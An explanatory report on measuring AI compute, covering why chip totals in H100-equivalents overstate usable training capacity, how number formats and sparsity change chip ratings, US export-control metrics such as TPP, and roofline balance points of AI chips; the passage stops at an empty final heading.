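# Why Installed Chip FLOP/s Overstates Usable AI Training Capacity

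## What a compute total counts and what training needs

AI compute is the computing power used to train AI models and run them for users. It comes from AI chips, processors that do many simple calculations at once. Many of them are graphics processing units (GPUs) made by Nvidia. No public register records who holds how many chips, so researchers estimate the numbers from sales, financial reports and press coverage. They then take each chip's peak speed from its specification sheet and add the speeds up. The total is the holder's compute stock, which researchers usually measure in H100-equivalents (H100e). A chip's H100e value is its peak speed divided by that of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024.

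Installed chips train a model more slowly than their combined FLOP/s suggests. Some are in storage or running models for customers, and those used for training spend a good part of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, counts chips in H100 equivalents (H100e) and calls the unit an "imperfect proxy" for performance in use. Training depends on usable training capacity, the rate of useful training arithmetic that the holder can sustain. This capacity is only a fraction of the installed total.

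### Why analysts add up chips

The case for counting chips rests on a link between compute and capability. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on regulating AI models by the compute used to train them, says that for a given model design and training method, the amount of compute directly affects what the finished model can do. Developers have acted on that link. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, mostly because developers used larger and faster machines. People can therefore read a list of who holds the chips as a list of who could build the next frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability), and a short list as a sign of concentrated power.

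Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held over 70 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while all Chinese companies together held just over 5 percent. Policy arguments use such numbers. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned that selling Nvidia's B30A chip to China would sharply shrink the total American "advantage" in AI compute.

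These shares depend on the counting rule. The 5 percent for China leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. A later entry in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, based on customs records, puts China at about 10 percent of the compute delivered since 2022, including Chinese-made chips. Pilz and colleagues counted large computing sites by location, covering an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, and put China at 15 percent in early 2025. All three figures add up rated speeds. Correcting for the capacity lost between the chip and the trained model would change the shares only if some holders lose a larger fraction than others.

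### Speeds, number formats and links

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication on numbers that the chip stores to limited accuracy. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a chip does these operations, just as kilometres per hour measures how fast a car covers kilometres. *Transformative AI and Compute*, an introduction to the subject, points out that "compute" can mean either the number of operations or the rate of doing them. A training run requires some number of FLOP, which chips perform at a rate measured in FLOP/s.

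Peak FLOP/s is the maximum number of floating-point operations a chip could do each second if it never had to wait for data. For the H100, this is about 989 trillion operations on 16-bit numbers, according to the reference table in *Hardware Assumptions and Units*. Pilz and colleagues calculate a site's total by adding up the advertised peak of every chip there. This gives 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the 200,000 chips in xAI's Colossus, the largest machine in their data in March 2025.

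The number format, or precision, sets how many bits the chip uses for each number. Pilz and colleagues compare the choice to writing a sum of money as $15,228,349,053.84 or as $15 billion. Using fewer bits loses detail, but the numbers take less room and the chip works faster. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that halving the bits roughly doubles throughput. The H100, for example, has a peak of 989 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits. One chip therefore has several peak speeds, and a total in FLOP/s means little without the number format.

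A chip has to fetch numbers from its memory before it can multiply them. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which it can fetch them, which is 3.35 terabytes a second on the H100. At two bytes per 16-bit number, that is about 1.7 trillion numbers a second, while the arithmetic units can do about 590 operations for every number that arrives. They stay busy only if the software uses each number many times before fetching the next.

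Chips also exchange data with each other, over links that differ widely in speed. The fastest links join a small group of chips, called a scale-up domain, such as the eight GPUs in a common type of server or the 72 GPUs in Nvidia's NVL72 rack. Nvidia's link for these domains is NVLink, which on the H100 carries data seven times as fast as PCI Express 5.0, the standard connection inside computers, according to figures in Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*. A scale-out network of slower cables and switches then joins the domains into one cluster. A cluster of 16,000 GPUs in eight-GPU servers has 2,000 domains, so nearly every pair of its GPUs can communicate only over the slower network.

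### What happens in a training run

Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts text well. In each step, the cluster computes the model's predictions on a batch of text, measures the error, calculates how each parameter contributed to it, and adjusts every parameter slightly. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, trained on 4 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per step at first and 16 million later.

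A large model does not fit on one chip. *MLSYSIM*, a modelling tool for AI systems (Reddi, 2026), gives the example of a model with 70 billion parameters, which fill about 140 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Training also needs memory for much more than the parameters. Meta's engineers therefore divided the job in four ways at once. They split blocks of parameters across chips, gave successive layers of the model to different chips, split long texts into segments, and had many groups of chips process different text in parallel. Chips that share a block of parameters need the fastest links, so they are usually in the same server. Groups that work on different text can tolerate more delay, so the engineers spread them across the wider network.

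At the end of each training step, groups of chips combine their results, and the next step cannot begin until the slowest group has finished, so a single slow GPU can hold up thousands of others. When tens of thousands of GPUs pause together to exchange data or save a checkpoint, a data centre's power draw can change by tens of megawatts at once, which is enough to matter to the grid.

One failed GPU may also force the entire job to restart. Reddi estimates the average time between failures in a cluster by dividing the average for one server by the number of servers. If each server failed once every five years on average (an invented figure), a cluster of 2,000 would have a failure about every 22 hours.

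Engineers track these losses with two ratios. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) compares the arithmetic a model's training step requires with what the chips could do at peak in the same time. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates MFU for an early Llama model of 65 billion parameters, whose developers reported about 380 tokens a second on each Nvidia A100, the chip before the H100. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, with a multiplication and an addition in the forward pass and twice as many operations in the backward pass. That makes about 390 billion operations per token, or 148 trillion a second on each chip. The A100's 16-bit peak is 312 trillion a second, so the MFU is a little over 47 percent. The paper's fuller count of operations gives 49 percent. The other half of the peak went to waiting and overhead,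 including any arithmetic the software repeated to save memory, because MFU includes only the operations the model itself requires.

Goodput is the share of a run's elapsed time that moves training forward. Engineers periodically save the model's state in checkpoints, and after a crash they resume from the last one. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2025), a study of Google's own AI chips, counts work as productive only once a checkpoint has saved it. A run that crashes once a day, repeats 40 minutes of work and needs 20 minutes to restart has a goodput of 23/24, or 96 percent.

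### From the stock to usable capacity

Each loss takes a share of what the one before it left, so the shares multiply:

Usable training capacity is the peak FLOP/s of the chips held, multiplied by five fractions. The first three are the share of chips that are installed and powered, the share of those assigned to training, and the share of those in clusters big and well connected enough for the run. The other two are goodput, the fraction of run time that advances training, and model FLOP utilization (MFU), the fraction of peak FLOP/s that the model's computations use during that time.

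Wongpanich and colleagues measure Google's fleet with a product of the same form. Its factors are the share of time a job has all its chips at once, the share of that time in which it makes progress that it keeps, and its speed relative to the theoretical peak. This product starts with chips already running in Google's data centres, but an outside count starts with chips sold, so it needs extra factors for chips that are not yet running and chips that do other work.

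Many of the chips in a compute total are not yet running or are used for work other than training. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100 equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, but that only 12 to 16 million were in operation, assuming installation takes one or two quarters. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development and serving users. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that most of OpenAI's 2024 research compute went to experiments, with a smaller part going to final training runs.

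A hypothetical company holds 100,000 H100s and wants to train one very large model. The shares in this table are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Step | Invented share | H100e left |
|---|---|---|
| Chips held | | 100,000 |
| Installed and powered | 80% | 80,000 |
| Assigned to training | 50% | 40,000 |
| In clusters big and well connected enough | 75% | 30,000 |
| Goodput | 90% | 27,000 |
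| MFU | 40% | 10,800 |

The company trains as fast as 10,800 H100s running constantly at peak speed, which is about 11 percent of its stock. A run of 10²⁵ operations in a 16-bit format would take 28 hours on the full stock at peak, but takes nearly eleven days at the usable rate. Small differences in the shares compound, so a rival with the same stock and shares of 90, 60, 90, 95 and 45 percent would have the equivalent of almost 21,000 H100s at constant peak speed.

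The product is accurate only if it counts each loss once. A calculation can account for a cluster's weak network by excluding the cluster or by using a lower MFU, but doing both counts the same loss twice. The MFU and the peak FLOP/s must also use the same number format. Meta states its Llama 3 MFU relative to the 16-bit peak, so multiplying it by the H100's 8-bit peak gives twice the correct result.

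Reddi treats memory, communication and raw computing speed as separate limits, and the tightest one determines how fast a training step runs. If memory is the main limit, a faster network may barely speed up training. An analyst therefore cannot calculate MFU by multiplying a memory penalty by a network penalty, and has to model or measure the whole step.

Some of these factors are easier to change than others. A company can decide to move chips from serving customers to training if they sit in a suitable cluster, but a missing power connection may take far longer to fix. How large a cluster must be depends on the job. Chips scattered over small sites are of little use for one giant run but good for experiments, so the same stock of chips has more usable capacity for many small runs than for a single large one.

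### Two meanings of "effective compute"

Writers on AI use "effective compute" for two different quantities. One is usable training capacity, meaning the hardware capacity left after losses, which is smaller than the installed stock. In forecasting, the phrase usually means hardware capacity multiplied by gains from better algorithms. Epoch AI, in an interactive model of when AI might transform the economy, defines "effective FLOP" as the physical operations that a given level of performance would have required if algorithms had not improved. If algorithms improve, this figure is larger than the physical operation count.

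The two senses of "effective compute" can give very different totals. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress at about 3.5 times a year. Applying one year of that progress to the invented company's stock, with no correction for losses, gives 350,000 H100e. Correcting for hardware losses and leaving out algorithmic progress gives 10,800 H100e.

An engineering gain raises either MFU or algorithmic efficiency. Running network transfers during computation raises MFU without changing algorithmic efficiency, while a method that trains the same model with half the operations doubles algorithmic efficiency and leaves MFU unchanged. MFU losses are specific to a cluster and the people who run it, whereas anyone with chips can use a published algorithm, so it need not change anyone's share of the total.

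That last point has a limit because some algorithms help only when there is a lot of hardware. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) tested both scale-dependent and scale-independent algorithms with nanoGPT, a small program for training miniature language models. The scale-independent algorithms gave a combined gain equivalent to up to 3.5 times the compute. The scale-dependent ones made the smallest models worse and matched the baseline only as the models grew. Experiments at that size cannot establish the numbers for frontier models, but they suggest that some algorithms can become useful only with a large stock of chips.

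Chips do more operations per second on shorter numbers, and Pilz and colleagues credit the move towards 8-bit training to both new hardware and new algorithms. A compute total based on peak 8-bit performance already includes the gain in speed, so a forecaster who starts from that total would count the gain twice by also including it in algorithmic progress.

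## Specification sheets: number formats and the H100-equivalent

The H100e total for a stock of chips depends on which peak speed the analyst takes from the specification sheets, and researchers have chosen differently.

### Three versions of the unit

Epoch AI's chip sales database converts chips to H100-equivalents (H100e) using their peak rate of 8-bit operations. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the peak 8-bit rate of an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because it believes that AI companies now widely use 8-bit numbers to run models and that the major labs also use them in training.

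Pilz and colleagues compare AI supercomputers by their 16-bit speed. Their data cover 2019 to 2025, when developers moved from 32-bit training to 16-bit and then partly to 8-bit. Rating every machine by its fastest format would have overstated the power of those from the early 2020s, because few developers then trained in 8 bits even when their chips allowed it. A 16-bit rating also exists for 92 percent of the systems they analysed. The researchers acknowledge that a 16-bit count misses the speed companies gained by moving to shorter number formats.

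The third measure, total processing performance (TPP), is operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format. The H100's TPP is 15,832 (in trillions) when calculated from its 8-bit speed and almost exactly the same from its 16-bit speed. Epoch AI uses TPP to analyze how much performance a dollar of AI chips buys.

Epoch AI's 2026 report on Huawei, the Chinese maker of the Ascend chips, is less clear about how it calculates H100e. The main text describes H100e as a ratio of TPP, but a footnote defines it as a chip's 8-bit speed divided by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second. Because the Ascend 910C has no hardware for 8-bit floating-point numbers, the footnote uses 16-bit speeds for that chip.

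For example, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026: 750,000 of the Ascend 950PR, 320,000 of the 950DT and 430,000 of the 910C. The two 950 models have the same arithmetic hardware, and each does 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 0.5 H100e. The 910C has about three quarters of an H100's speed, according to the specifications in the Institute for Progress report *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). These figures give a total of about 870,000 H100e, close to Epoch AI's published figure of 880,000. The 950 does 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, exactly twice its 8-bit speed, so TPP would give the same result for it, but the two rules disagree on Nvidia's newest chips.

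### How far the values differ

The table gives peak speeds in trillions of operations per second and the H100e value calculated from each. The Ascend has no 16-bit entry because Epoch AI's report gives only its 8-bit and 4-bit speeds.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | TPP | H100e by 16-bit | H100e by 8-bit | H100e by TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,979 | none | 15,832 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
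| Nvidia B300 | 2,500 | 4,500 | 13,500 | 54,000 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | – | 1,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The B300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100's Hopper generation. It counts as 50% more H100-equivalents by TPP than by 8-bit speed. Similarly, a B300 equals 4.5 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs by 8-bit speed and 6.75 by TPP.

The small drop from 2.5 to 2.3 probably comes from mixing two versions of the chip. Nvidia sells the B300 by itself and, under the name GB300, as part of its NVL72 racks. According to Epoch AI's notes on its sales estimates, the rack version is rated 10 percent faster. A GB300 does 5,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. The 16-bit figure that people quote for the B300, 2,500 trillion, is half of that, so it seems to be the rack figure. With consistent specifications, a standalone B300 is worth about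 2.3 H100e at either 16 or 8 bits, and a GB300 about 2.5. By TPP, the values are 3.4 and 3.8.

The much larger jump in the last column comes from the hardware. Speed usually doubles each time the number of bits is halved, which keeps TPP the same in every format. Nvidia's B200, the Blackwell model before the B300, follows this pattern, with 4,500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 9,000 at 4 bits. For the B300, Nvidia raised the 4-bit speed to 13,500 and left the 8-bit speed unchanged. Its TPP is therefore 36,000 when calculated from the 8-bit speed and 54,000 from the 4-bit speed. The convention is to use the highest figure, which is 50 percent above the B200's, but a developer gets the extra performance only by calculating in 4 bits.

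Epoch AI writes in its sales database that the choice of measure makes little difference in most cases. That was a fair description when Hopper chips dominated the stock. But the GB300 is an exception, and it accounted for $32 billion of about $60 billion in chip spending in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's price analysis.

The same analysis shows how much the choice of number format can affect estimates of a chip's value. It reports that performance per dollar, measured by TPP, has grown about 49 percent a year since 2023. In the fourth quarter of 2025, a dollar spent on GB300s bought 2.33 times as much TPP as a dollar spent on H100s, compared with 1.76 times for the GB200, the rack version of the B200. By that measure, the GB300 is about a third better value than the GB200. But the two have the same 8-bit speed, and the GB300 costs more. Recalculating with 8-bit speed lowers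 the GB300's figure to 1.55, about 12 percent below the GB200's. Changing only the GB300's figure lowers the average for all chips bought that quarter from about 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar to 1.9.

The choice of metric also changes comparisons between companies. Suppose one company has 100,000 GB300s and another has 110,000 of Google's TPUv7s. At 8 bits, both have about 253,000 H100e. By TPP, the first has 379,000 and the second still has 253,000, because the TPU has no comparable 4-bit units. The ratio between them changes from 1:1 to 3:2, although neither company's hardware has changed.

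IFP argues that TPP gives misleading comparisons between chip generations because it counts a 4-bit operation as half as useful as an 8-bit one. Industry experts told IFP for its December 2025 report that AI companies were not yet using the Blackwell's faster 4-bit units for training. OpenAI used 4-bit numbers in training its GPT-OSS models, but part of the arithmetic needed more bits, so the work had to run on the 8-bit units. Hopper chips can also get some of the benefit of 4-bit numbers when running models, by storing a model's parameters in 4 bits and calculating in 8.

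IFP uses 8-bit speed as its main measure and also reports 4-bit results. It estimates that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would have a 21-fold lead over China in AI compute produced in 2026 when measured by 8-bit speed, and a 49-fold lead when measured by 4-bit speed. As long as developers do not train in 4 bits at scale, 8-bit speed is the better default for estimating training capacity, and the TPP figure is an upper estimate for holders of the newest Nvidia chips. Whether developers adopt 4-bit training at scale will depend on experiments with low-precision training.

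### Dense speeds and speeds "with sparsity"

Nvidia's specification sheets often list a second, higher speed marked "with sparsity". A matrix is sparse if many of its numbers are zero. When a developer arranges the zeros in a pattern that the chip supports, the chip can skip the multiplications by zero and process the matrix in half the time. The sheet counts the skipped operations as if the chip had performed them, which doubles the rating. A dense speed assumes that the chip does every multiplication.

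CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs, tells its customers to calculate MFU with the dense figure, because published values use it and the figure with sparsity is twice as high. An engineer who divides by the sparsity figure will report a well-tuned run at 20 percent of peak when other teams would report it at 40 percent.

Mixing sparse and dense speeds produces wrong H100e values. The B300's 8-bit speed with sparsity is 9,000 trillion operations a second. Dividing that by the H100's dense 8-bit speed of 1,979 trillion gives 4.5 H100e, twice the correct value. The mistake is easy to make because the H100's 16-bit speed with sparsity is also 1,979 trillion, twice its dense 16-bit speed of 989 trillion. Someone who mistakes 1,979 trillion for the dense 16-bit speed will credit every H100 with twice its real performance and carry the error into any total based on that figure.

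Chip counts can also be double the true number, because each Blackwell GPU contains two dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, spoke of six million Blackwell GPUs shipped through October 2025, which Epoch AI interprets as six million dies, or three million complete chips. On that reading, multiplying six million by the speed of a complete chip would give twice the real capacity.

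### Measures in US export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, uses TPP to decide which chips need a licence. The definition in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all the processing units on the chip.

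MacTOPS is a chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The TPP formula includes a factor of 2 because chipmakers count the multiplication and the addition separately on their specification sheets, so a calculation that starts from a published FLOP/s figure has to leave it out. BIS uses the maker's highest claimed speed, excluding sparsity, and the number format that gives the highest TPP. In its example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

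A second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's logic dies, counting only dies made with non-planar transistors. Entry 3A090 of the control list uses both measures to classify AI chips. Paragraph a covers the more powerful chips, and paragraph b covers the next tier down.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
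| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Under a limit on TPP alone, a maker could avoid the licence requirement by splitting a fast design into several small chips, each with a TPP below 4,800, which a buyer could join up again. The rule also covers density, and the small chips would have the same density as the large one, so most of them would still need a licence. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres fall outside both paragraphs unless their TPP is 4,800 or more.

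All of this depends on someone reporting the chip's speed accurately, so the 2025 text requires factories that make advanced logic chips to presume that a chip falls under paragraph a. They can overcome the presumption with a data sheet from an approved designer, or by certifying, under set conditions, that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

#### The A800 and H800

The export controls that BIS introduced in October 2022 required a licence only for chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) describes China's use of AI systems and supercomputers for military planning and for weapons design, including nuclear weapons. Combining the two limits suited the aim of restricting these systems, because they need many chips working together.

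To comply with US export controls, Nvidia made the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips but the same speed at the arithmetic that matters for AI. In its count of the world's Hopper chips, IFP credits an H800 with 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, the same as an H100. The two chips therefore count equally in an H100e total, although the H800 loses more time when a training run moves data between chips.

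Prices suggest that buyers did not mind the H800's slower links much. Epoch AI's notes cite 2023 prices of about $280,000 for a server with eight H800s and $270,000 for one with eight H100s. Scarcity may explain part of the H800's price, since Chinese companies could not legally buy the H100. The A800 and H800 together made up roughly a fifth of Nvidia's AI chip revenue until late 2023.

In October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the old paragraph and its four subparagraphs with the simpler paragraphs a and b. Slowing a chip's links no longer exempted it. The A100's 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second give it a TPP of 4,992, just over the upper limit, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that limit. The versions made for China had the same arithmetic speed, so the new rule stopped their sale.

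#### The H20

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, went on sale in February 2024, this time with reduced arithmetic speed. It does 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which paragraph b begins to apply to chips of moderate density. To avoid the paragraph's other branch, it also needs a density below 3.2, which at that TPP requires more than 740 square millimetres of logic. That rules out a small, fast chip but allows a slowed-down large one.

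The H20 has about one seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed, so it counts as only 0.15 H100e, but Nvidia left its memory bandwidth high. Pilz and colleagues report that it runs some AI models for users about as well as an H100 does, because that work often depends on how quickly the chip can read its memory. IFP estimates that Nvidia had sold about 1.46 million H20s by the end of 2025, or roughly 218,000 H100e. The H100e figure is a reasonable guide to the arithmetic these chips could add to a training run, but it understates their value for serving customers.

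By Epoch AI's figures, a dollar spent on H20s in 2024 bought about a third as much TPP as a dollar spent on H100s, yet Nvidia sold about a million H20s that year. Chinese buyers had few alternatives, so part of the higher price per unit of TPP reflects export controls. The rest is consistent with customers paying for memory bandwidth, which TPP leaves out. The US government banned H20 sales in April 2025 and later approved limited quantities under licence.

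#### The 2026 rules

BIS has since added a memory bandwidth limit to its licensing policy. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a Hopper chip with the H100's arithmetic speed and more memory, to China in return for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra. A rule published in January 2026 put the policy into effect. BIS (2026) considers licences for China case by case when a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Other chips at this level face a presumption of denial. The H200 is below both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second, while the B200 exceeds both, with 36,000 and 8,000.

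The choice of number format determines whether at least one chip exceeds the limit. IFP puts the B30A, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia hoped to sell to China, at roughly half the performance of a B300. Half of the B300's TPP is about 27,000, which is over the limit. Calculated from its 8-bit speed, the B30A's TPP would be about 18,000, which is under it. The B30A exceeds the limit only because of its 4-bit units, which developers had yet to use for training at scale.

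In November 2026 BIS began to apply TPP to whole stocks of chips. BIS (2026) describes the aim as closing off remote access, in which a company rents advanced chips in a third country because it could not import them. Chips now need a licence if they are bound for a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies, or companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP in total. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the limit applies to a single site or to linked sites that share work, and a data centre that later starts providing such access needs authorization for chips it already has.

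Twelve million TPP is about 758 H100s or 222 B300s. The two stocks are equal under the law, but the B300s have about a third less combined 8-bit speed. A provider with Hopper chips can therefore offer more computing power for 8-bit training before it needs a licence. This hardly matters for frontier training at the scale of hundreds of chips, but it would matter if governments adopted the same unit for much larger limits.

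Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the November rule, in force since 19 November, also rescinded the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule and its worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips. More targeted requirements replaced it, including new ones for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the rule narrows the ways chip factories can overcome the presumption about a chip's performance when its designer lacks approved or authorized status.

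### The case for a measure taken from paper

Epoch AI calls H100e an imperfect proxy because it is based on paper specifications. It still defends the metric, arguing that operations per second is the single most useful measure because an AI chip's basic purpose is to perform operations.

That defence is stronger for training than for running models. IFP reports that arithmetic speed usually limits training, while memory bandwidth usually limits answer generation. Pilz and colleagues likewise recommend FLOP/s for judging training capability and memory bandwidth for judging how well a machine serves users or handles long texts. Peak speed is therefore a sensible place to start when judging who could train a frontier model.

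A count in H100-equivalents (H100e) is not enough on its own, because it reflects only the chips' arithmetic ratings. The Ascend 950PR and 950DT have the same H100e value, but the 950PR reads its memory at 1.6 terabytes a second and the 950DT at 4. Huawei intends the 950PR for processing the user's input, a stage of running a model that needs less bandwidth. An H100e total counts the two chips equally, and correcting for that requires calculating the limit set by memory.

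Software differences are harder to correct for. Pilz and colleagues cite an assessment by the research firm SemiAnalysis that AMD's MI300X was less useful than the H100 for large-scale training, despite its higher theoretical speed. Epoch AI expects the same of Huawei's chips, whose programming tools are much less mature than Nvidia's. Both judgements concern the fraction of peak speed that engineers can reach in practice. Specification sheets don't list that fraction, and it can rise as the tools improve, even if the chips stay the same.

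Switching from 8-bit speed to TPP changes the H100-equivalent value of a B300 by a factor of 1.5, which is similar to the uncertainty in the chip counts. Most of Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals for sales span a factor of about two, or roughly 1.5 times in either direction from the central estimate. An analyst can remove the uncertainty about number formats by stating one format and using it for every chip, but the uncertainty in the counts will remain until companies disclose how many chips they hold.

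## Calculating the limit set by memory

The Ascend 950PR and 950DT have about the same H100e value, but the 950DT reads its memory 2.5 times as fast. The extra bandwidth helps only with jobs where memory limits the chip's speed, and a short calculation can identify those jobs.

### The roofline model

Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2009), in *Roofline*, introduced the calculation to help programmers see why their code ran far below a processor's peak speed. They describe a job by its operational intensity, the number of operations the processor does for each byte it moves to or from main memory. The formula is:

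Attainable speed = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte).

Their first example is a server with AMD Opteron X2 processors, which can do 17.6 billion operations a second and move 15 billion bytes a second from memory. A job that does one operation per byte is memory-bound, because the data arrive only fast enough for 15 billion operations a second. At two operations per byte, the memory could support 30 billion operations a second, but the processors can do only 17.6 billion, so the job is compute-bound. On a graph, the limit rises with operations per byte and then goes flat, like the outline of a roof.

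The corner of the roof is the balance point, which Williams and colleagues call the ridge point. It equals peak speed divided by memory bandwidth, and a job with fewer operations per byte than this cannot reach peak speed. The Opteron X4, the X2's successor, had slightly more than four times the peak speed but the same memory bandwidth. This raised the balance point from about 1 to 4.4 operations per byte, so jobs with less than one operation per byte gained almost nothing from the X4.

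Williams and colleagues tested the model on four machines, each running four scientific programs. An Intel Xeon server had the highest peak speed, 75 billion operations a second, while a Sun server peaked at 19 billion. On a job with 0.25 operations per byte, the Xeon reached 2.8 billion and the Sun 7.3 billion, because the Sun had much faster memory. Across the tests, the balance point predicted performance better than peak speed did. These were small general-purpose servers, but the same formula applies to AI chips.

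### Balance points of AI chips

At 16-bit precision, the H100's balance point is 989 trillion operations per second divided by 3.35 terabytes per second, or 295 operations per byte. The table shows the same calculation for other chips.

| Chip | 16-bit peak (trillion operations/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Balance point (operations per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 295 |
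| Nvidia B300 | 2,250 | 8 | 281 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 547 | 4 | 137 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 486 | 1.6 | 304 |

The B300's figure is for the standalone chip. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* lists that chip's 16-bit speed as the same as the B200's. Lockwood, who keeps a reference site on AI hardware, lists the rack version, the GB300, at 2,500 trillion operations a second, which gives it a slightly higher balance point of 313.

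The Ascend figures come from Lockwood's summary of a Huawei technical paper and describe the fastest version of each chip, but Huawei also sells slower versions. Huawei lists a cabinet of 64 950DTs that works out to 486 trillion 16-bit operations a second per chip, and its eight-chip server works out to 425 trillion. All these versions read memory at 4 terabytes a second, so the balance point falls as low as 106. The 8-bit speeds vary in the same way, so a 950DT is worth 0.52 H100e in its fastest version and 0.41 in the server. Counting every 950 as 0.5 H100e slightly overstates Huawei's capacity.

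Nvidia also sells versions of a chip with different specifications under one name. The H100 data sheet includes a plug-in card with about 76 percent of the standard model's arithmetic speed but only 60 percent of its memory bandwidth, which gives it a balance point of 378.

Arithmetic speed grew faster than memory bandwidth for several generations. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) gives figures that imply a balance point of 139 operations per byte for Nvidia's V100 of 2017 and 208 for the A100 of 2020. The trend since the H100 depends on the number format. Nvidia's preliminary figures for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, are 4,000 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, 17,500 trillion at 8 bits, and a bandwidth of 22 terabytes a second. That is 182 operations per byte at 16 bits and 795 at 8 bits, compared with 591 for the H100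 at 8 bits. Rubin will therefore be easier to keep busy than the H100 when developers train in 16 bits, but harder when they use its 8-bit units.

### Multiplying large matrices

Pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, consists mostly of multiplying large matrices. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations, because each of the n² results is a sum of n products. The chip reads two matrices and writes a third, moving 3n² numbers in total, or 6n² bytes at 16 bits per number. This works out to about n/3 operations per byte.

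Larger matrices therefore need less bandwidth per operation. An H100 reaches its balance point at n = 886 and the 950DT at n = 410. At n = 4,096, the job does 1,365 operations per byte, more than four times the balance point of any chip in the table.

This calculation assumes that the chip keeps all three matrices in its cache, a small, fast memory close to the arithmetic units, until it finishes. At n = 4,096 the matrices take up about 100 megabytes, which would fit in the 128-megabyte cache that Lockwood lists for the Ascend 950. Software splits bigger matrices into blocks that fit, and the block size then replaces n in the calculation.

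Real chips come fairly close to their limit on this work. Blablová and Rahman cite SemiAnalysis tests in which an H100 multiplied dense 16-bit matrices at 700 to 750 trillion operations a second, roughly 70 to 75 percent of its peak. Under the roofline formula, the chip could reach its full peak of 989 trillion, so memory bandwidth does not explain the shortfall. Software overhead and the chip's power limit are possible causes.

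Blablová and Rahman point out that some parts of training are memory-bound, including the update that adjusts the parameters at the end of each step. In Adam, a common update method, a chip using 32-bit numbers moves about 28 bytes and does about a dozen operations per parameter. At that ratio, about 0.4 operations per byte, an H100 runs at less than 0.2 percent of its 16-bit peak.

The update is short, however. If Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model were spread over 128 H100s, each chip would move 89 gigabytes per update, taking 26 milliseconds. A training step of 16 million tokens on 16,000 H100s takes about six seconds if each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second. The update would take less than half a percent of the step.

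### Generating text one token at a time

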